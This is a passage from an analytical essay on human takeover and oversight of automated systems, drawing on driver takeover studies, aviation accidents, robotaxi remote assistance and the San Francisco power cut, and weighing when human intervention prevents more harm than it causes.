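The vehicle covers these distances before the driver begins to act. Braking from 65 mph at half the acceleration of gravity takes another 86 metres, so a driver with the average takeover time would stop about 165 metres after the warning.

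The longest takeover time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In studies that compared long and short warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 39 metres. In a smaller number of studies, drivers took 1.19 seconds longer if their eyes had been closed beforehand, and 1.41 seconds longer if the warning was purely visual than if it included sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

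Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Many experiments repeat the emergency to collect more data, so their averages may underestimate how long a driver would take when facing one for the first time in years.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times. The two may have classified urgency differently. The later review also links short takeover times to harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes, so a fast takeover is a poor sign that the driver is in control.

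Averages also obscure the most dangerous cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means did not include drivers who never reacted, and that a crash may involve an extreme case, such as a sleeping driver. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but the drivers may have been trained testers who were already watching the road.

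Liang and colleagues propose judging a warning by its "takeover buffer":

buffer = time available − takeover time

If a car gives seven seconds' warning, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over has 4.3 to spare, while one who needs nine is two seconds too late. But drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

One earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, considered ten seconds enough for a driver to take over. At 65 mph, the car would have to detect that it needs help about 290 metres in advance. It can do that for the end of a motorway, but not for a ladder that falls off the lorry in front. A human takeover can therefore handle limits the car can predict, but sudden hazards need an automatic response.

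### Air France 447

Pilots usually have more time to take over than drivers do, but they can still fail when the handover is sudden. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

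According to the final report of BEA, the French accident investigation agency, when the autopilot disconnected, one copilot immediately announced that they had the controls, then raised the nose to 11 degrees, making the aircraft climb. The other copilot read out warning messages in a disorganised way and repeatedly asked the first to descend. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began to sound continuously, but the copilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

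The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the crew still did not understand the situation once it was correct again. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the computers no longer had valid speeds. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

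AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, BEA attributes the excessive control movements to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

The cockpit had all the controls the crew needed, in two sets. At one point the second copilot took priority without saying so, and the first took it back almost at once. But the crew lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

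Making the handover less abrupt would be a better remedy than taking away the sidesticks, which would not have helped because the autopilot had disconnected and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the automation had held the existing nose angle and engine power for a minute after losing its speed readings, the crew might have had time to work out what had happened.

### Advice and remote driving

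When a robotaxi rider can't take over, the company's remote staff usually help instead. In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the car or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to follow the advice. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these they use. Interiano writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can only advise, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. The table compares three robotaxi companies, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, using their letters to the senator, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and the Markey office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

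| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can remote staff suggest a path? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can they move the car themselves? | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | No | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Where they work | United States and the Philippines | United States | United States |
| Staff on duty | About 70 for 3,000 cars | Not published | Not published |
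| One-way delay | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Up to 333 ms | Not published |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote to the senator. Tesla's staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems. They may drive it directly only after everything else has failed, and the car must be stationary when the session begins.

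Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. A remote driver sees the road late, and the car then receives the command late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres before it can respond to an event, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph it travels about two metres, so Tesla's speed limit is sensible. An adviser already takes several seconds to answer, mostly to look at the scene and decide, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a waiting car.

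All the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. But his office cites a federal crash-investigation finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors detect, but it is much less able to check an answer about what something means, because it asked the question when it was unsure itself.

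Zoox told the senator in March 2026 that all its remote staff were already in the United States, so the location rule in its July exemption doesn't change its current practice but prevents it from moving those jobs abroad later. The senator's report lists longer delays, foreign data laws and the lack of a US driving licence as objections to overseas staff. The licence seems the most relevant of these to giving advice, since an assistant needs to know what drivers must do when an American school bus stops. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on local road rules.

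Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars for each person on duty. That is plenty of staff if each car needs help once a day, but far too few if each needs it every minute. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request a person's confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

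Over 1,500 Waymo cars got stuck, according to a March 2026 city hearing summarised in the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo's account does not give a number. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

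Shared help can run out quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,500 cars are in the dark area, each needs a confirmation after every two minutes of driving, and 70 people take 30 seconds to answer each request. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 11 minutes, driving for two of those minutes and waiting for the other nine.

Doubling the staff would still leave each car waiting more than three minutes. But if the cars needed to ask only once every 20 minutes, the original 70 people would be busy about half the time. Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

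Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. The two are hard to separate, because the software's requests created the backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Each one may have made a single crossing a little safer, but together they left cars blocking streets. The cars were in effect waiting at approval prompts. A car that stops in a junction to wait does far more harm than a software agent that stops at 2 a.m.

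The remedy is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake could disrupt thousands of cars in some other way, and a failure of the mobile network could cut them off from remote staff. Zoox told the senator that it watches how busy its staff are and can add people, transfer work to another centre or offer fewer cars. Offering fewer cars reduces new trips but doesn't move a car that has already stopped in front of a fire station.

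Recovery can also depend on the order in which cars move. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each car separately may therefore tell one to go before its path is clear.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who argues that the episode shows a need to regulate remote help. A regulator could start with a drill that requires a company to clear several hundred stopped cars within a set time. This would test the staff, software and data link together without making the company publish its staffing ratio, which Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing.

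### The Cybercab's joystick

Sometimes the quickest way to clear a road is for someone standing next to the car to move it. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, but its touchscreen can show a virtual joystick. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026), sliding the joystick up or down appears to move the car forwards or backwards, and sliding it sideways appears to steer. Buttons beside the joystick stop the car and sound the horn.

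The joystick is for police officers, firefighters and other first responders, who must call Tesla's support line and show a badge to use it. According to Tesla's rescue sheet, they must also be in uniform and may move the car only briefly, to a safer location.

In September 2026, Matthew Skrzypczak got into a Cybercab as a rider and found the joystick already on the screen. He tried to drive, but the car did not move. Another rider, David Moss, had the same experience. The camera images in both cars showed Tesla charging stations, so the screen may have been left over from a mode for positioning the car at a charger.

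Tesla had evidently separated displaying the joystick from enabling it, which protected both riders. But the wrong screen could still cause trouble. Moss wrote that he couldn't use any of the apps, and if the usual pull-over icon was also missing, a rider would have had to remember the overhead Stop button. TechSpot (2026) reports that some of the camera pictures seemed to be old and from another place, and the rider might have steered by them if the joystick had worked.

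A more serious weakness of access by telephone is that it depends on the company answering. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's hotline for first responders was also slow, and city officials complained that one response took almost an hour. A joystick that requires a phone call could be unusable in the same emergency that overwhelms the remote staff. Firefighters might then have to push the car and turn its front wheels by hand. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* quotes Tesla's warning that pushing the car in the wrong mode can overheat the motor and risks an electric shock.

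A physical key held by the fire service would work without a call. Somebody could steal the key, but the thief could do little with it if it allowed driving only at walking pace.

### Taking over from an agent and handing back

Taking over from a software agent is usually much easier. A user of Magentic-UI, for example, can take control of the agent's browser, and the web page will normally stay as it is while the user reads it. Taking 20 seconds to understand an ordinary form therefore delays the task by only 20 seconds. Some tasks have deadlines, however, such as bidding in an auction or buying concert tickets that a shopping basket holds for ten minutes.

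Understanding a large project can take much longer than that. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor agents doing office work. A programmer who has let an agent write most of a program may need days to understand the code well enough to repair it, and the programmer's skill may have faded too. If the program runs a shop's checkout, customers can't buy anything until it's repaired, so being able to edit the code by hand doesn't guarantee a timely takeover.

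Giving a task back to the agent is often harder than taking it over. Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip and has found a flight on Tuesday. The user takes over the browser, books a cheaper flight on Wednesday and lets the agent continue. If the agent still has Tuesday in its notes, it may reserve a hotel for the wrong night, or treat the Wednesday booking as a mistake and cancel it.

A car that resumes driving after a person has moved it has less of this problem because its sensors show its position and surroundings. An agent can look at the current page, but the page may not show what the user did elsewhere or why. Before resuming, the agent should check the flight, list what has changed since it stopped, and ask about anything it can't explain. The user could also leave a short note, such as "Wednesday is deliberate". These steps let the agent catch up before it takes over, as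 plant operators do by arriving early for their shift.

Changes the user makes during a takeover can also invalidate earlier approvals. If the user approved a hotel payment and then changed the flight, the program should discard that approval and ask again. The program should avoid recording what the user types during a takeover, since people often take over to enter a password or card number.

### When designers can leave takeover out

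Bainbridge advises that a dangerous process should shut down automatically if shutdown is simple and cheap. If the process has to be kept stable instead, as with an aircraft in flight, a person can take over only if they have enough time to work out what is happening. Very fast failures need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the process.

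This suggests that the overseer's takeover control can be removed only if the system can always reach a safe stopped state without that person and somebody else can recover it from there.

| System | Can it always stop safely by itself? | Who else can recover it? | Can designers remove the overseer's takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | No | Nobody outside the aircraft | No |
| Car whose driver must watch the road | No | Nobody in time | No |
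| Robotaxi | Usually | Remote staff, field crews, first responders | Yes for the rider, if recovery is fast enough |
| Software agent | Usually, if it can pause between steps | A colleague with access | Often, but keeping it costs little |

An emergency landing system such as Garmin's Autoland can meet both conditions for a passenger in a small aircraft, because it lands the aircraft and stops it on a runway where other people can help.

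The "always" requirement is difficult for robotaxis to meet. A robotaxi that can't pull over without an answer from remote staff fails the first condition whenever its data link is down or the staff are too busy to respond.

A stop also stays safe only for a limited time. A car parked at the kerb can wait all afternoon for a mechanic, but one that blocks an ambulance needs to move within seconds. The second condition therefore holds only if

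recovery time < time for which the stopped state remains safe

and it has to hold when hundreds of cars stop together. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis failed this test. Steering wheels for the riders would have helped only where a car had a sober, licensed passenger willing to drive, and would have done nothing for the empty cars. The companies need more field crews and a way for responders to move a car without telephoning first.

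## Whether human intervention causes more errors than it prevents

Few riders in San Francisco's stalled robotaxis could have made good use of a steering wheel, and some engineers argue that fitting one makes a driverless car more dangerous. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's driverless car project, argued before a US Senate committee that when a car is safely making every driving decision, controls that let a passenger change its path "may make the operation of the car less safe" (*Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, 2016). The case for leaving the brake pedal out of robotaxis is partly based on the same idea.

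Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The system makes fewer errors than the person.
2. The person can't reliably tell the system's errors from correct actions that look surprising.
3. Intervening is itself risky.
4. Therefore, removing the control reduces harm.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. Someone who usually intervenes by mistake may still prevent more harm than they cause, if each needless intervention wastes a minute and the rare correct one saves a life. Supporting the conclusion therefore also requires an estimate of how much harm each kind of intervention does or prevents.

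### Google's employee trial

Google reached its view after lending self-driving Lexus cars to its own employees in the autumn of 2012. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the software. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over, and they knew a camera was filming them. But one of them turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

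Urmson told reporters that some employees trusted the technology too much. *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (Pritchard, 2014) reported that Google thought it more practical to build a car that needed no driver than to keep such people alert. Astro Teller, the head of the Google X research division, drew the same conclusion in a March 2015 talk. Engadget's *Google ditched the steering wheel because people are unreliable* (2015) quotes his view that humans are not a "reliable backup" for the software.

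Google did not publish how many volunteers stopped watching or how many failures, if any, they missed. Still, the trial is good evidence that promising to watch and being filmed don't keep people attentive, and that a car's safety should not depend on its rider.

It is much weaker evidence for removing the rider's controls. People who aren't watching mostly fail to intervene, but the case for removal depends on people intervening wrongly. A backup that works one time in ten is unreliable, but it may be worth having if it does little harm the rest of the time. Google itself kept a human backup during testing. Urmson told the senators that all its prototypes had removable steering wheels and pedals so that trained test drivers could take over.

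### The driving record

Urmson attributed 94% of US accidents to human error in his testimony. NHTSA, the source of that figure, cautioned that it identifies the last failure in a chain of events, not the cause of the crash. The figure also leaves out new errors that software might make. Funk and O'Neil mention robotaxis that stopped in the middle of the road or struggled to leave a parking lot, which sober human drivers seldom do.

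Crash records are better evidence. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. So the researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars.

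| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two Waymo crashes. Across the four cities, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and had 81% fewer crashes involving injury.

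Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers' injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, though the periods and definitions differ.

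No such comparison is possible for the other companies because they don't have to report their mileage or whether a human was driving, as IIHS complains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long made the same complaint. For example, Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox's cars, which would be a much better record than human drivers have if the cars had driven ten million miles, but a much worse one if they had driven one million.

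*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. It covers every US operator that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. But the method can't establish which cars are safer, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every kind would show the same mix.

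Jang also found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, with no occupants who could be injured. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury.

There is strong evidence, at least for Waymo, that the software crashes less than people do. But these studies compare software and people driving whole trips, while an overseer intervenes in only a few trips, which are not a random sample. A passenger who drives much worse than the software might still correctly recognize that the road ahead is flooded.

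Waymo achieved this record with a pull-over button in its cars and remote staff responding to the cars' requests for guidance, so the crash rates can't show that the cars would be safer without the button.

### Judges, hiring managers and AI advice

The best support for the claim that people can't recognise a system's errors comes from outside transport. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

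The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less prone to overreact to striking recent events.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. New staff stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. Managers who made more exceptions to its ratings hired staff who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. If the managers had been acting on sound knowledge of the applicants, their exceptions should have improved the results.

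*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI system, but adding people made the results worse when the AI system outperformed them. Combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two on decision-making tasks and to do better on tasks that involved creating something.

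Most of these experiments tested systems from before mid-2023, but Anthropic's 2026 experiment with professional testers suggests the same conclusion. The testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the AI reviewer missed, and adding their review could have made the results worse overall if they had also refused many safe commands.

Judges, however, have an unusually hard job. They can't know in advance whether a defendant will come back for trial, and they may never learn whether a decision to detain was right. Many failures of a driverless car are obvious to anyone. Mike Johns needed no knowledge of software to see that a car circling a parking lot had gone wrong. Riders can also smell smoke, feel ill or recognise an attacker, and the car's sensors may detect none of these things. Such riders resemble the minority of judges who had useful private information.

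Riders are much less reliable when the car has the better view. If the car brakes for a child whom a rider in the back seat cannot see, the braking looks like a mistake to the rider. Pressing a stop button then does no harm, because the car is already stopping, but pressing an accelerator, if the rider had one, might kill the child. The damage from a misjudgement therefore depends on what the control allows the person to do.

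### A motorcycle in Mountain View and two airliners over Überlingen

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of a road in Mountain View, California. A car on its left began moving into its lane to get around a truck. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The Waymo car and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

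Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) explains that the driver was looking at the car ahead and had not seen the motorcycle, while the software was tracking both. In the company's simulation, the software would have slowed down and moved slightly within its lane, avoiding both vehicles.

This is a clear example of a harmful intervention by a trained person who was paying attention. Waymo was judging its own product, but its account is plausible, since a driver can't look in two directions at once. The harm came from the driver's steering. If the driver's only option had been to ask the car to slow down or pull over, the software would still have been tracking the motorcycle.

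The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 had far worse consequences. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude. Each carried a collision avoidance system, which exchanges signals with the other aircraft and advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The only air traffic controller on duty was working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of the controller's warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

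Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system advised its crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend. The 757's crew also descended, as their own system advised. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

If the controller had said nothing, or the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the system, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. Germany's accident investigators also blamed contradictory rules about which instruction pilots should follow, so distrust of the system does not fully explain why the crew disobeyed it.

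Aviation authorities responded by changing the rule so that pilots must now follow the collision avoidance system even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The change gave the system priority for one decision, in which it has better information than the controller and seconds matter, but left pilots with their controls and controllers with their radios.

### Failures that people caught

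Test drivers have also prevented crashes. Waymo estimated how many by simulating what its cars would have done if the drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained person at the wheel.

For each takeover, Waymo used the recorded sensor data to simulate what the same version of the software would have done from the moment the driver intervened. It then checked whether the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of anyone else. Where paths crossed, the other person might still have avoided a collision by reacting to what the software did. If the software would have braked for a pedestrian, for example, a driver behind would probably have braked too. Waymo therefore used a model of human reactions to simulate the other person's braking or swerving. If the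 two still collided, it estimated the severity of the impact.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers prevented no contact. In the other 27, the car would have hit something or been hit if the driver had not taken over. Two collisions that did happen would have been somewhat worse without the driver. Five of these 29 events would probably have been violent enough to set off an airbag.

If 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of the takeovers, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. Drivers took over for many reasons, few of them related to safety, so the low percentage supports the argument against intervention less strongly than it appears to. In Google's earlier figures, which isolate the safety cases, test drivers took control 69 times in one reporting period (Fortune, 2016). Simulations showed that 13 of these takeovers prevented a contact. Google's software would have been to blame for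 ten of the 13 contacts, and other drivers' recklessness for three.

In the Phoenix simulations, by contrast, nearly every event began with somebody else's mistake. In one, a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. The software would have braked to a stop in its lane, and the other car would have hit it at 29 mph. Even if the system makes fewer errors than a person, the person can still prevent harm in cases like this, where the system has made no error.

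Waymo's drivers were professionals whose whole job was to watch the road. Their record supports keeping a trained driver in a car whose software is still under development, but it gives no reason to expect a passenger to do as well.

Pilots are the other large group of trained overseers. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA object that safety researchers study pilots' errors much more than their successes. Human error is usually estimated to contribute to about 80% of airline accidents, or about 310 accidents in 244 million flights over the decade to 2016. But observers on routine flights found that crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of them. At that rate, crews dealt with malfunctions on nearly 49 million flights over the decade, more than 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

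The ratio exaggerates what pilots prevent. Most malfunctions are minor, and many of those flights would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. But even if only one malfunction in 10,000 would otherwise have led to an accident, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, roughly 16 times the number their errors contributed to. The comparison depends on the true proportion, which nobody knows.

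The automation clearly failed on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send false readings of the angle between the wing and the air. The flight control computers were designed to filter out such errors, but a particular pattern of false readings got through. Although the autopilot had already disconnected, the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply, then did so again less than three minutes later.

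The captain pulled back on the sidestick, which seemed to have no effect at first, but then the aircraft responded and the captain brought it back to its altitude. The crew could not identify the fault and did not know whether it would happen again, so they flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, but everyone survived.

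Australia's accident investigators found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and its sister model, the A340. By that standard, the software was very reliable. But with the autopilot off, a pilot had to bring the nose back up and land the aircraft.

### Why harmful interventions are easier to count

The motorcycle collision injured someone and led to a report to the state and a public apology. If the driver's swerve had prevented a collision instead, few people would have heard of it. Records of interventions therefore overrepresent failures, because successful interventions mostly go unrecorded.

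Suppose riders intervene 1,000 times, preventing 30 crashes, causing five, and making no difference the other 965 times. Without controls, there would have been 30 crashes instead of five. But a crash database will contain only the five, so an analyst who relies on it will wrongly conclude that riders cause crashes and never prevent them.

The same problem affects studies of judges. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to estimate these missing outcomes. A firm likewise never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

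The way officials classify a crash can also affect who gets the blame. Waymo's report on the motorcycle collision lists the car as in "conventional mode" because the driver had taken over. Teoh and colleagues would have attributed the crash to the automated system, as they do crashes in which a supervisor takes over for a last-moment manoeuvre. Neither label is wrong, but a count of harmful interventions needs a separate category for such crashes.

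Supervised driving also biases results in the software's favour. Schwall and colleagues warn that the outcome with a test driver may differ from what would have happened without one. If a company counts only actual crashes during testing, it credits the software with avoiding every crash that its drivers prevented, so removing the drivers because of that record would be a mistake.

Simulation helps correct both biases, but Waymo's models give each road user a single reaction, although real people vary. The models are also reasonably trustworthy for only a few seconds after a takeover. Schwall and colleagues therefore call the results informative but not definitive. A traffic simulation also leaves out events inside the cabin, so it can't estimate how often a rider's stop request prevented someone from choking on smoke.

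Robotaxi companies could collect better evidence at little expense by logging every pull-over request, asking the rider for the reason, and simulating the rest of the trip. They could then publish how many requests prevented harm, how many caused it, and how many miles were driven. Crash reports alone are not enough to determine whether riders' interventions do more harm than good.

### One justified intervention in 112

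Even a perceptive overseer will usually be wrong to intervene if the system rarely fails. Suppose a driverless car fails on one trip in 10,000. Its rider notices and catches 90% of failures, and intervenes needlessly on 1% of sound trips. In a million trips:

- the car fails 100 times, and riders catch 90 of these failures;
- the other 999,900 trips are sound, and riders intervene in 9,999 of them.

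Riders therefore intervene 10,089 times, and about one intervention in 112 is justified. There are 111 needless interventions for each failure caught, so the control reduces harm only if catching a failure saves more than 111 times the harm of a needless intervention. In general, the control pays if

*H* / *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *d*)

where *H* is the harm saved by catching a failure, *h* is the average harm of a needless intervention, *p* is the chance that a trip goes wrong, *d* is the share of failures that riders catch, and *f* is the share of sound trips on which they intervene.

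The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Share of interventions that are justified | Harm saved must exceed harm of a needless intervention by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 112 | 111 times |
| Riders catch every failure | 1 in 101 | 100 times |
| Riders intervene needlessly on 0.1% of sound trips | 1 in 12 | 11 times |
| The car fails on one trip in 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 11 times |
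| The car fails on one trip in a million | 1 in 11,112 | 11,111 times |

Making riders more vigilant barely helps, because they already catch most failures. Reducing needless interventions, for example by telling riders why the car has stopped, helps much more. The last row shows the strongest argument against intervention, which is that as software improves, a control can start to cause more harm than it prevents, even if people use it as well as before.

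By contrast, Google's early self-driving software failed often enough to make a human driver worthwhile. Test drivers took over for safety 69 times, and 13 of those takeovers prevented a contact. The other 56 prevented nothing, so each success had to outweigh only about four needless takeovers.

The calculation also counts every intervention as a mistake if the car was driving correctly. But a rider who stops the car because they feel sick or have spotted a friend on the pavement gets what they wanted, even though the car had not failed. Similarly, users often interrupt software agents to add information or to finish the work themselves.

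### Asking the car to pull over and grabbing its wheel

The harm a needless intervention can do varies greatly between controls. If a rider asks the car to pull over, the software still watches the traffic and chooses where to stop, so a mistaken request usually wastes only a minute or two. If the rider grabs a steering wheel, they replace the software's judgement with their own, perhaps at 65 mph and without having checked the next lane. The risk from a brake pedal falls between these two, because it can stop the car in a bad place but can't steer it into anything.

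An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a crash does $100,000 of harm and each needless intervention wastes $1 of the rider's time. Suppose that needlessly pulling over leads to a crash once in 100,000 times, needlessly braking once in 1,000, and needlessly grabbing the wheel once in 100. The failure rate and the rider's skill are the same as in the original example.

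| Control | Average harm of a needless use | A caught failure must save more than | Does it pay if it prevents one $100,000 crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-over request | $2 | About $220 | Yes, easily |
| Brake pedal | $101 | About $11,000 | Yes |
| Steering wheel | $1,001 | About $111,000 | No |

The pull-over request would prevent more harm than it causes even if riders were very poor overseers. If they caught only 1% of failures instead of 90%, there would be 9,999 needless requests for each failure caught. Those requests would do about $20,000 of harm in total, much less than one crash. With overseers that poor, the brake pedal would cause far more harm than it prevents, so the case for it depends on how well passengers would use it, which nobody has measured.

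The argument therefore applies only to some controls, and most strongly to those that let an untrained person steer or accelerate. It is a good reason to leave the steering wheel out of a robotaxi that can stop safely by itself, but not to remove the pull-over button, because a mistaken request to pull over does so little harm. Urmson himself was referring only to a passenger changing the path of a car that was driving safely.

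The argument is also weak against controls that make a software agent wait. Pausing an agent that is doing nothing wrong usually delays the user by only a few seconds, and blocking an email delays the email. Both become harmful if the work is urgent or if constant prompts wear down the user's attention, but a designer can deal with that by asking less often. The argument applies more to controls that let a user take over the work, such as editing a live database by hand.

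Taking over an airliner can be as dangerous as taking over a car, as Air France 447 showed, but if the pilots don't take over, there may be nobody flying the aircraft. Better training and clearer rules about when to trust the automation, such as the rule introduced after the Überlingen collision, reduce the risk without removing the pilots' ability to take over.

An average failure rate can also be a misleading guide to whether riders need a control in a disaster, because the cars in a fleet run the same software and may all fail together. In a wildfire or an earthquake, half of them might fail on the same day. Of 10,000 trips that day, riders with the same skill would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 failures and intervene needlessly 50 times, so 99% of their interventions would be justified. Frightened riders would probably make more mistakes, but even if they intervened needlessly on 20% of the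 trips without a failure, more than 80% of their interventions would still be justified.
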